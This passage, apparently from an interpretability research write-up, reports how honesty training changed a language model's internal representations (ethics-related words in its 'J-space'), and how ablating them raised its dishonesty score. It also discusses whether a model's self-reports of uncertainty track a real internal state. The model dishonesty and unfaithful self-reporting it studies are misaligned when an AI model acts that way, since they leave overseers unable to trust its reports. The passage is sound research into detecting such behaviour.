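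After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more common in the model's J-space while it read the context. When the researchers removed 176 such words, its dishonesty score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. Training had therefore changed what the model computed when nobody asked it to reflect, and that change accounted for most of the improvement.

This is useful for shaping behaviour, but it makes self-report harder to study through training. If a model is trained to report uncertainty, its reports may become accurate because the training gave it access to an existing state, or because the training created a state that matches the reports. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to use a tool that does not depend on the model's reports to measure the state before training, then check whether the trained model's reports match that state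 or a new one.
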